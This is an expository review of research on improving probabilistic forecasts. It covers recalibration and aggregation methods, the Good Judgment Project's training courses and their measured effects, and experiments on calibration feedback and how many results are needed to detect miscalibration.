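The guarantee also covers only the overall result, so a rule can satisfy it and still make forecasts worse after people change. Suppose a group's 70% forecasts come true 85% of the time for 500 questions and then, after the group improves, 70% of the time for another 500. The rule gains about 0.022 per question in the first half. In the second half, its estimate still includes the earlier results, so it raises forecasts that no longer need correcting and loses about 0.011 per question. It still finishes ahead over all 1,000 questions, as the theorem guarantees.

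The proof also requires each outcome to arrive before the next forecast, but the GJP's questions stayed open for 109 days on average. And the forecaster must use a limited set of probabilities, because the rule has no history for a probability she has never given.

### Asking forecasters about each other

An analyst with no past questions may not know whether to raise or lower an average forecast. An average of 60% should go up if the forecasters started at 50% but down if they started at 70%, and the forecasts alone may not show where they started. *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018) proves that when many experts each get an independent hint from the same kind of source, and the analyst doesn't know how informative the hints are, no formula has a better worst case than always saying 50%.

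Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, get the missing information by asking each person a second question, namely what the others will say on average. People who lean towards "yes" expect the others to lean that way too, but less strongly. The analyst fits a straight line through the answers,

expected average of others = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast,

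and finds the point where the two are equal, β₀/(1 − β₁). If the evidence for each outcome is equally strong on average, this point is the group's shared starting point.

For example, suppose people who say 90% expect the others to average 78%, and people who say 50% expect 62%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0.42, so the starting point is 0.42/(1 − 0.4), or 70%. If the group's average is 60%, it is below the starting point, so the members' evidence points towards "no". Stretching the average away from 70% with an exponent of 3 gives 38%, while stretching it away from 50% gives 77%.

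They tested this on 910 tasks, in each of which 79 to 98 people judged a statement about science, the capitals of US states, American football or whether a drawing was worth more than $10,000. Most of the science statements came from *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), which had used the second question to choose whom to give more weight. People tended to believe the statements, true or not. The table shows how often each starting point moved the average in the right direction.

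| Stretched from | 437 true statements | 473 false statements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 416 | 210 | 69% |
| Estimated starting point | 270 | 433 | 77% |

The method was right more often overall, but it wrongly lowered the probabilities of 167 true statements, so the estimated starting points were probably often too high. The corrected forecasts were still better calibrated than forecasts stretched away from 50%, which made statements look more likely to be true than they were.

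The method can estimate the starting point without a track record, but it can't estimate the exponent that way. Peker and Wilkening tried several exponents, and 3 and 3.5 gave the best calibration on the tasks they were testing. It is also unclear how much the second question would add in geopolitics, where forecasters may not share a bias as strong as the tendency to believe plausible statements.

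### Learning from a lopsided crowd

Powell and colleagues look for the same kind of hidden knowledge without asking a second question. If a few people know something decisive, their forecasts will sit far from everyone else's and give the distribution a long tail on one side. Statisticians measure this lopsidedness as skewness. Probabilities near 0% or 100% are naturally skewed because they have no room on one side, so the method subtracts the skewness that a standard curve with the same average and spread would have. The combined forecast is

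log odds = a + b × (log odds of the average) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3).

The constant a corrects forecasts that are generally too high or too low, b extremizes, and a positive c moves the result towards the minority. The analyst fits all three to past questions, so the method needs a record for the crowd but not for individual forecasters.

If 80 people say 30% and 20 people say 95%, the average is 43%. With a = −1, b = 4 and c = 2, which are close to the values that worked well in tests, the combined forecast is 51%. Without excess skewness, the same average would give 11%.

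They tested the method on 462 of the Good Judgment Project's questions and on 500 general-knowledge statements, fitting it on nine tenths of each set and scoring it on the rest. The scores are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Method | GJP questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Extremized average | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Average of the five best forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
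| Skew-adjusted extremized average | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The adjustment cut the extremized average's error by about 25% on the GJP's questions and about 10% on the statements. It helped most where a minority had foreseen an event, as on some questions about whether a leader would leave office. Both kinds of extremizing also made the scores more variable, because a bold forecast that turns out wrong scores very badly. Powell and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the adjustment when there are at least 30 past questions with at least 30 forecasts on each.

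The researchers divided the questions at random, so they fitted and tested the method on questions from the same seasons. This makes the test easier than forecasting a new season with a new crowd. But the two data sets involved very different tasks, and the fitted values of b and c were similar in both. Only the constant a differed significantly, because people overestimated the general-knowledge statements more. An organization starting a new tournament could therefore reuse an exponent fitted to a similar crowd whose members also work separately, but it should fit the constant to its own questions.

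## Training in probabilistic reasoning: its content, effect and duration

A correction fitted to old questions can fail when the questions or the crowd change. Training may be less exposed to this problem, because someone who has learned to look up how often similar events happen can do so for a new question. The GJP tested this in all four of its seasons by randomly assigning some volunteers to an online course of an hour or less and comparing their scores with those of volunteers who took no course, on questions that appeared over the following months.

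### What the volunteers learned

In the first season there were two courses, each about 45 minutes long. One, scenario training, taught people to imagine more ways events could unfold. They learned to challenge their assumptions, look for the main causes, describe a best and a worst case, and choose a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. They also learned not to expect too much change, and to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes don't add up to more than 100%. According to Chang and colleagues, US intelligence agencies already trained their analysts in a very similar way.

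Probability training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to extend past trends cautiously, to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to use a statistical model where a good one existed. It also covered calibration, resolution and common biases. The GJP summarized this as CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The course included a quiz in which volunteers rated their confidence in their answers and then learned how accurate they had been.

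In the second season, the GJP merged the two courses and added graphics and more quizzes. In the third season, it revised the lessons after watching its best forecasters, and added a module on politics. The new course, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, had ten lessons.

| Letter | Lesson |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: find out how often similar events happen |
| H | Hunt for information that bears on the question |
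| A | Adjust the forecast as news comes in |
| M | Models: use a mathematical or statistical one where it fits |
| P | Post-mortems: review old forecasts to see what went wrong |
| S | Select the right questions, where you know more than others do |
| K | Know the power players and what they want |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | Other perspectives |
| W | Wildcards: leave room for accidents and rare shocks |

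The course hardly changed in the fourth season, except that S now meant choosing how much effort to spend on each question.

### A comparison class for one question

The question about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011 illustrates the first lesson well. A trained forecaster first asks how often such clashes happen, whereas someone without training might start from the latest news, such as an angry statement from Beijing, and guess from how tense things seem. A rate of one clash every 18 months or so would imply a probability of 20%, where the GJP's best forecasters began.

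The base rate also determines how fast the forecast should fall. If clashes are equally likely on any day, and the chance of one in the full 122 days is 20%, then with d days left

chance of a clash = 1 − 0.8^(d/122).

This gives 11% on 1 November and about 4% on 11 December. The forecaster then adjusts for anything unusual, such as a new naval patrol, usually by only a few percentage points.

Choosing the class is the difficult part. A forecaster who counts only battles between navies will get a lower number than one who also counts fights between coast guards and fishing crews, though the question covered both. If one reasonable class suggests 10% and another 30%, a forecaster following the lesson on averaging would start near 20%.

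Anyone who had followed the formula scored badly because of the killing on 11 December, but events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25.

### The first two seasons

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups averaging 177 people each. Each group received scenario training, probability training or no training, and its members worked alone, alone but with a view of the spread of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. In the second season, the GJP dropped scenario training as a separate course and compared trained with untrained people, working alone and in teams, with a little over 200 people in each of the four groups.

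Both courses improved accuracy in the first season, probability training more than scenario training. Trained people also did better in the second season. The table shows average Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale, without and then with probability training, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 1, alone | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
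| Season 1, teams | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Season 2, alone | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Season 2, teams | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.16 → 0.16 |

Training improved the accuracy of people who worked alone by 6% to 10% at every stage. Teams gained at least as much in the first season, but in the second they gained only in the middle weeks. That season, untrained people working alone did much worse than the other three groups. One explanation is that team members learn from each other some of what the course teaches. All teams also received guidance on standards of evidence and on how to criticize each other's forecasts, whether or not they took the course. An organization whose analysts already argue over their forecasts might therefore gain less from training, though the first-season results are evidence against this.

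The second-season comparison probably understates the benefit of training. Some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before, and if it still helped them, the gap between the groups was smaller than it would have been if no one in the untrained group had been trained before.

### All four seasons

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to all four seasons. They included only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a season. The scores are again on the 0 to 2 scale.

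| Season | People, untrained and trained | Brier score, untrained and trained | Improvement | Chance that a trained person beats an untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 and 119 | 0.42 and 0.38 | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 194 and 205 | 0.39 and 0.34 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 116 and 97 | 0.34 and 0.32 | 6% | 59% |
| 4 | 131 and 102 | 0.38 and 0.35 | 7% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the averages and spreads of the standardized scores, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve. It would be 50% if training had no effect. So the course helped, but many untrained people still forecast better than many trained ones. On the standardized scale, the trained group led by between 0.07 and 0.15, while an invitation to an elite team improved scores by 0.265.

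The average improvement over the four seasons is about 9%, close to the 10% that Tetlock and colleagues credited to training. For the fourth season, the text of Chang and colleagues' paper swaps the two groups' standardized scores. It gives −0.01 for the trained group and −0.08 for the untrained group, which would mean that training did harm, while their table gives the reverse. The table must be right, since the raw scores and a separate breakdown for new forecasters both agree with it.

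Training improved scores less in the last two seasons, and one reason may be that the untrained forecasters were more accurate. Forecasters from the other ACE teams joined the GJP at the start of the third season. The untrained newcomers scored 0.33 that season, better than the 0.36 of the untrained people already in the GJP, and training improved newcomers' scores by only 3%.

People with higher scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy made better forecasts in every season, but they did not gain more from training. They gained slightly less from the scenario course in the first season, and there was no clear difference in gains after that. An organization therefore has no reason to limit the course to staff who score highest on such tests.

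### Whether probability training beat scenario training

The two papers disagree on whether probability training helped more than scenario training. Mellers and colleagues found that it did in the first season (p = 0.026, so a gap at least this large would turn up by chance less than 3% of the time if the courses were equally good). Chang and colleagues found no difference, with improvements of 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training.

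The two analyses covered different people. Chang and colleagues left out everyone who worked in a team or could see other people's forecasts, and probability training had its advantage mostly among those people. In the last week of a question, people working alone scored 0.29 after either course (lower scores are better). Those who could see the spread of other forecasts scored 0.23 after probability training and 0.28 after the other course, and people in teams scored 0.19 and 0.24. The lesson on averaging may explain this, since it is most useful to people who have other forecasts to average. There is little evidence that the choice of course matters for people working alone.

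Analysts at the intelligence agencies that paid for the research have already had something like scenario training, so their gain from a probability course may be closer to the difference between the two courses' effects than to 10%.

### Calibration and resolution

An analyst can correct overconfidence with a recalibration curve, so it matters whether training does anything that a curve could not. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied all 2,860 people who made at least one valid forecast in the first three seasons. They compared the probability each person gave to the answer they thought most likely with how often that answer was right.

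| | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement in their scores. If all of someone's forecasts are 4.3 points too confident, their score worsens by 2 × 0.043², or about 0.004, on the 0 to 2 scale. If the forecasts are 2 points too confident, it worsens by about 0.001. The difference of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the 0.04 by which probability training improved the average score in the first season. The true share must be larger, because overconfidence was worst in the boldest forecasts (those of 100% came true only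 84% of the time), but it is probably still well below half.

The rest has to come from resolution, meaning that trained people were better at telling which events would happen. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution in each of the first two seasons, with much stronger evidence for resolution. Scenario training had no effect on overconfidence, according to Moore and colleagues, yet it improved the scores of people working alone by as much as probability training did. Training therefore seems to improve forecasts in a way that relabelling the probabilities can't.

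### Which lessons helped

In the fourth season, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten lessons they had used. They wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69% of them. Chang and colleagues compared the scores of the forecasts for which each lesson was ticked, with lower scores being better.

| Lesson ticked | Explanations | Average standardized score |
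|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortems | 88 | 1.04 |
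| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained group | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When Chang and colleagues tested all ten lessons together, only the lesson on comparison classes had a clear link to better scores. The lessons on other perspectives and post-mortems were linked to worse scores. When they excluded those two and compared the rest of each module, the probability lessons were associated with better forecasts, but the politics lessons were not.

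The forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the table is not a ranking of what works. Forecasters are more likely to cite a comparison class when a question has an obvious one, and such questions are easier to forecast. An example is whether a country that tests missiles every few months will test another. Post-mortems look bad because people usually write them after a forecast has gone wrong. The forecasts with no box ticked also scored better than the average of those with one, which would be odd if trained people did better only because they used the lessons.

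Of the ten lessons, the one on comparison classes still has the strongest case. It agrees with decades of laboratory research on base-rate neglect, and the difference from the other lessons was large. Trainees ticked the box for comparison classes on fewer than one explanation in ten, so spending more of the hour on that lesson might improve the course.

The gains were smaller in the two seasons that included the politics module than in the two that didn't. This is weaker evidence against the module than it may seem, because no one was randomly assigned to take the course with or without it. Still, an organization with only an hour for training has little reason to include it.

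### More updates and smaller ones

Trained people updated their forecasts more often, averaging 1.58 forecasts per question in the first season against 1.35 for the untrained group. Since frequent updaters tend to be more accurate, some of the benefit of training may come from this habit. Chang and colleagues estimated how much by multiplying the effect of training on updating by the effect of updating on accuracy. For the first season they got 0.02 on the standardized scale, about a sixth of the trained group's total lead of 0.12.

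They report a similar figure for the third season and no significant effect in the second and fourth. In their discussion they say that updating explained part of the gain in three of the four seasons, but their results support this for only two. The third-season figures are also inconsistent. Trained people reportedly averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, but they made an average of 113 forecasts each, and everyone in the sample had answered more than 30 questions. That allows at most 3.8 forecasts per question, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to different people.

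Updating was therefore probably a small part of the effect. Mellers and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another way. In both seasons they studied, training still improved accuracy after they controlled for when people first forecast on a question and how many forecasts they made.

The size of the updates matters as well. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied people who worked alone in all four seasons. They measured the average size of each person's updates, which is 28 points for someone who moves from 25% to 45% (20 points) and then to 9% (36 points). The most accurate forecasters made many small updates, and training improved accuracy partly by making updates smaller.

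Small updaters had their advantage from the start, because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Their success is therefore no reason for people to hold back when the news changes. *Research summary prediction polling*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when researchers recalculated people's forecasts with every update made 30% smaller, the scores became clearly worse. Making every update 30% larger improved the scores very slightly. So training probably works mainly by giving people a better starting point, which a comparison class provides.

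### Effort, choice of questions and people left out

The untrained volunteers received no course, so some of the trained volunteers' gain could come from feeling that the project had invested in them. *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*, a discussion on the same forum, raises the worry that training makes people take the job more seriously. It also notes the lack of scores based only on each person's first answer. Such scores would remove the benefit of frequent updating.

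The first-week scores nearly fill that gap. People have little time to update in a question's first week, yet those who worked alone improved from 0.44 to 0.40 in the first season and from 0.46 to 0.42 in the second. Trained people didn't work longer either. In the fourth season they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasts and explanations, against 4.1 for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. But the scenario course took as long as the probability course and helped people working alone as much, so we can't rule out that any thoughtful course would have helped them.

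The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first season, and from the third season the course taught them to pick questions where they had an advantage. Standardized scores can't fully correct for this, so some of the later gains may come from better choice of questions rather than better judgement. Skill at choosing questions would be of little use to an analyst whose manager assigns them.

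The rule that people had to answer more than 30 questions could also have exaggerated the benefit of training. If the first-season groups were all about the average size of 177, about 86% of the untrained people met the threshold but only about two thirds of the trained ones did. If less serious people forecast worse, dropping more of them from the trained groups would raise those groups' average accuracy even if the training had no effect.

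This can't explain the whole effect, though. Mellers and colleagues found a benefit in the first season without using that threshold. The improvement was largest in the second season, when Chang and colleagues' sample included nearly everyone the GJP had assigned to work alone.

### How long the effect lasts

The effect of training lasted throughout a season. Chang and colleagues calculated each group's average score for every day of every season, and the trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end. Moore and colleagues found that training reduced overconfidence by about the same amount throughout the year. In earlier laboratory studies, the benefits of training shrank over time and carried over poorly to other tasks.

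IARPA also released a few new questions each week, on whatever seemed important at the time, so the course could not have prepared anyone for particular ones. The trainees' lead therefore carried over to subjects they had never practised on, and it lasted about nine months. A fitted exponent can't be relied on to carry over or last in this way, as the changes at Metaculus showed.

Volunteers could go back to the course material during the season and regularly saw their scores, which may have reinforced what they had learned and helped the effect of training last. Moore and colleagues point out that if people forgot the lessons while improving with experience, the two effects could have cancelled out. The effect may not last nine months in an organization that gives the course once and never scores its analysts.

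It is unknown whether the effect lasts longer than a season, because the GJP almost certainly retrained people every year. Returning volunteers stayed in the same group, and the GJP gave the course at the start of each season, with different content each time. *Research summary prediction polling* states that the training happened once per nine-month season. So when Mellers and colleagues write that the benefits lasted across two seasons, they are describing two courses, each followed by a season in which trained people did better.

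If the first course had a lasting effect, returning volunteers who had taken two courses should have a larger lead over untrained people than newcomers who had taken one. In the second season, the returners' lead was 0.16 on the standardized scale and the newcomers' was 0.10. In the third, the leads were 0.13 and 0.05. But both differences between returners and newcomers are about the size we would expect from chance, and the people who came back may have been the ones who found the course useful.

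The GJP's design allowed a better test. At the start of the second season, it randomly assigned the people who had received scenario training to either probability training or no training. Those assigned to no training had taken one course and then gone a whole season without another, so comparing them with people who had never taken a course would show whether any of the gain lasted into a second year. Mellers and colleagues instead counted them in the untrained group.

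### Whether the result repeats

The four seasons with a positive result are not independent, because many people took part in more than one. Comparing trained newcomers with untrained newcomers is a cleaner test. The trained newcomers' lead was not statistically significant in any single season after the first, but pooling those three seasons gives a lead of about 0.07 with a standard error of 0.03, which is unlikely to be luck. The fourth season contributes most, since 207 of the 233 people analysed that year were new. The GJP therefore did in effect repeat its own result on new volunteers, with an effect about half as large as in the first two seasons.

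A later IARPA tournament, separate from the GJP, recruited a more varied group of people. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that it confirmed many of the GJP's findings about who forecasts well, such as that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which comes from that tournament, is about identifying good forecasters early. Neither result is evidence of whether the course works on people unlike the GJP's volunteers.

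Staff who take the course only because they have to might gain less from it than the volunteers did, or more if they start out more overconfident. An agency could find out by giving the one-hour course to a random half of its analysts now and to the other half a year later.

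## Feedback and practice

The GJP's volunteers saw their scores all season, and this feedback may help explain why the effect of a one-hour course lasted for months. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of feedback. Suppose an analyst gives a ceasefire a 90% chance of holding until June, and it collapses in April. Outcome feedback is the news that it collapsed. Performance feedback describes her overall record, such as her average Brier score or how often events she puts at 90% happen (say, only 70% of the time). Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, such as the invented rule that ceasefires without outside monitors rarely last a year.

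Only the rule about monitors directly helps the forecaster judge which ceasefires will hold. Performance feedback can teach her to say 70% instead of 90%, but a recalibration curve could make that correction for her. She can learn both lessons from outcomes, but she has to work them out herself from many cases.

### Why weather forecasters learn more easily

Weather forecasters are well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also well calibrated, and that all three groups get timely feedback. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain every day gets 365 clear results a year, all about the same kind of event. The average GJP volunteer forecast 65 questions in total, on many subjects, and the questions stayed open for months.

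Forecasters learn even less from feedback on rare events. If an analyst gives each of fifty possible coups a 2% chance and is right, she will see at most one coup 74% of the time. If the true chance is 4%, twice her estimate, she will still see at most one 40% of the time.

Slow results cause another problem when events are linked. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who learn every earlier outcome before making their next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. For example, a forecaster in January might give each of ten countries a 70% chance of avoiding a recession because she sees a 30% chance of a global crisis that would hit them all. By December, either all ten countries or none will have avoided a recession. Even if 70% was exactly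 right, her forecasts will have come true 100% or 0% of the time, and she would draw the wrong lesson from a calibration curve. If the results had arrived one by one, she could have adjusted her later forecasts.

Quick results may not be the whole explanation. Stone and Opel (2000) point out in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that meteorologists also get training in calibration, which most medical and clinical psychology programmes barely teach.

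### What each kind of feedback improves

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known experiment on performance feedback. People answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and giving the probability that they were right. After each session they saw their calibration graph and scores and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern, though the two experiments together trained only 24 people.

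In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal studied real forecasts instead of answers to quiz questions. People gave probabilities for 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration made people better calibrated, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but no better at telling winners from losers. Feedback on resolution did not improve any measure.

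Stone and Opel compared performance and environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half of the slides were hard. They then randomly assigned the students to three groups, each with a different 45-minute session. One group received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, another had a lesson in art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table shows the results for the hard slides before and after the sessions, with Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale.

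| | Calibration feedback | Art history lesson | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback nearly halved students' overconfidence but did not improve their resolution. Students who received it mostly stopped answering 0% or 100%, as the researchers had advised, but they still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Only the students who had learned some art history beat that score.

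However, the lesson raised overconfidence on the easy slides from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel suggest that it presented its rules as more reliable than they were, so students reasonably thought they had learned more than they had. The researchers conclude that training should include both kinds of feedback. An organization with enough past forecasts to fit a curve could instead teach the subject and use the curve to correct the overconfidence.

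Outcome feedback has less predictable effects. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which people answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the right answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In a 1997 study of a vocabulary test, seeing the answers made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel infer that the effect of feedback on overconfidence depends largely on how accurately it shows people their own performance.

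The largest of these experiments found that neither outcome nor performance feedback made people better calibrated than those who got no feedback. In Martin and Mandel's (2025) *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another judged which of two urban areas had more inhabitants. The outcome feedback group learned after each question whether they were right. The performance feedback group also saw a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, how over- or underconfident they had been. Martin and Mandel describe the scoring rule as a logarithmic score modified to be more intuitive. Greenberg (2018) discusses the rule in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, which argues that a rule for practice needs other qualities besides being proper.

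The older studies may have found different results because they included personal discussion, which the newer experiments left out, or because their samples were small. Either way, showing people their scores may not calibrate them.

### Better judgement or just less confidence

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether their training lasted. Three months to a year after training 24 people, they brought back 16 of them and gave them 500 new or half-forgotten questions without any feedback in between. They compared this group with 13 untrained people and with eight researchers, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence. They dropped one trained and one untrained person who had misread the instructions.

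| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the others, so the effect seems to have lasted. The researchers had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident.

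But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained people had become better judges of their own knowledge. Like most people's, their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the questions. When the share of right answers rose by ten points, the trained group's confidence rose by only three points, compared with four for the untrained group and six for the researchers. The trained group may have done well because the test was about as hard as the questions they had practised on. On an easier test, they would probably have been too cautious. They had in effect memorized a correction, which, like an exponent fitted to old questions, may not suit questions of a different difficulty.

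Kelly and Mandel found something similar among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course teaches people to compare their confidence with a bet on a spinning wheel, to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to learn from repeated tests with feedback. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

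The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Averaged over both tasks, their bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1, but this average combines overconfidence on the ranges with underconfidence on the statements. Analysts who improved more on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course.

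Intelligence analysts may not be overconfident at work. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that were underconfident overall. A course that lowers everyone's confidence would make such forecasts worse, so an agency should check whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before buying one.

### Whether the lesson carries over to other subjects

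General-knowledge quizzes are convenient for practice because the answers come immediately, but they are useful only if what people learn carries over to real forecasts. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training in one subject carries over to another. The 54 participants, students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering, gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number. Feedback on a general-knowledge test raised the share of the trained group's ranges that contained the answer from 42% to 59% on a second such test. On petroleum engineering questions, their share was 50%, higher than at the start but about the same as in the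 group without feedback. More of the untrained group had studied calibration before (72% against 40%), which may have hidden some benefit of the training. Babadimas and colleagues also describe a 1999 study in which general-knowledge training made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories, but no more accurate.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports the most encouraging result. In a forecasting tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The app's exercises were generic and took less than half an hour, with no instructor. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores, so the training carried over to a subject the app had not taught.

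The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the result depends on coarsened exact matching. This method sorts people into broad groups with similar characteristics, compares trained and untrained people within each group, and drops anyone without a counterpart. It can only balance characteristics that researchers have measured. If the students who took the harder exercises seriously were also more interested in football, matching might not remove that difference. The forecasts also covered a single football season, and if that season had many upsets, anyone who had learned to be less confident would have scored better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Together with Martin and Mandel's larger null result, it suggests that quick automated practice has a small effect at best.

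### Three years of feedback in the tournament

Moore and colleagues analysed GJP data covering a much longer period, with 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions over three seasons. In the first month of the first season, forecasters were on average 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third season, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. The smaller gap may not reflect learning, because the questions had changed and people are less overconfident on easier questions even if they have learned nothing.

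Forecasters in their first, second and third years were about equally well calibrated. Whether calibration improves within a season is unclear, because Moore and colleagues report that it improved from the beginning of a season to the end, but later write that they found no such improvement.

None of this shows whether feedback works, because the GJP didn't randomly withhold Brier scores from anyone. Every volunteer saw them once ten questions had closed, and the scores changed each time another closed. Feedback may have had no effect, or it may have had its full effect within weeks, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment. The volunteers also had little overconfidence to correct, averaging only 2 points against about 9 in a review of earlier studies. They may have been well calibrated from the start because they knew they would be scored, because they had to give a probability for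 every possible answer, or because of the kind of people who volunteer.

The comparison by experience is also flawed because the people with three years' experience had chosen to stay, and Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters, who may have learned the most. In the GJP's training trial, volunteers who practised more were more accurate, but they chose how much to practise. A future tournament could test whether feedback improves accuracy by showing scores to a random half of its forecasters.

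### How many results a person needs

A calibration curve drawn from a few forecasts mostly shows luck. Suppose someone says 80% on n questions and is perfectly calibrated. The share that come true will typically miss 80% by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

which is 13 percentage points after 10 questions, 6 after 50 and 4 after 100. A reasonable rule is to take a gap seriously only when it is at least twice this size. The table shows how many forecasts of 80% she needs before an error of a given size reaches that threshold.

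| How often her 80% forecasts really come true | Forecasts of 80% needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16 |
| 70% | 64 |
| 75% | 256 |
| 78% | 1,600 |

Even with these numbers, she would miss the error about half the time by chance. To detect it four times out of five, she would need about twice as many.

This may explain why most of the learning in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment came right after the first session. A large error is obvious after 200 questions, but small errors are hard to see even after thousands, and people can't learn from errors they can't distinguish from chance.

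The course that Kelly and Mandel studied tells people that they are not yet calibrated if their score on 20 true-or-false questions is more than two points from the score their confidence implies. If everyone said 75% on every question, about 19% of perfectly calibrated people would fail this test, and 59% of people who are right only 65% of the time would pass.

A full calibration curve needs even more data because it splits the forecasts into groups. If the average GJP volunteer's 65 questions fell evenly into five groups, each point on the curve would be based on 13 questions. A perfectly calibrated person would then have about a 10% chance of seeing eight or fewer of her 13 forecasts of 80% come true.

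The calibration error in the Brier score has the same problem. In a group of n_k forecasts that all say f_k, luck alone produces an average squared gap of f_k(1 − f_k)/n_k. Weighting each group by its share of the N forecasts cancels n_k, so the total error due to luck is

(1/N) Σ f_k(1 − f_k).

A perfectly calibrated person who makes 50 forecasts, using all eleven probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, would on average show a calibration error of about 0.033 by chance (the sum of p(1 − p) over the eleven probabilities, 1.65, divided by 50). Stone and Opel's students judged 50 hard slides in each test, and their calibration error after feedback was 0.067, so luck may account for about half of it.

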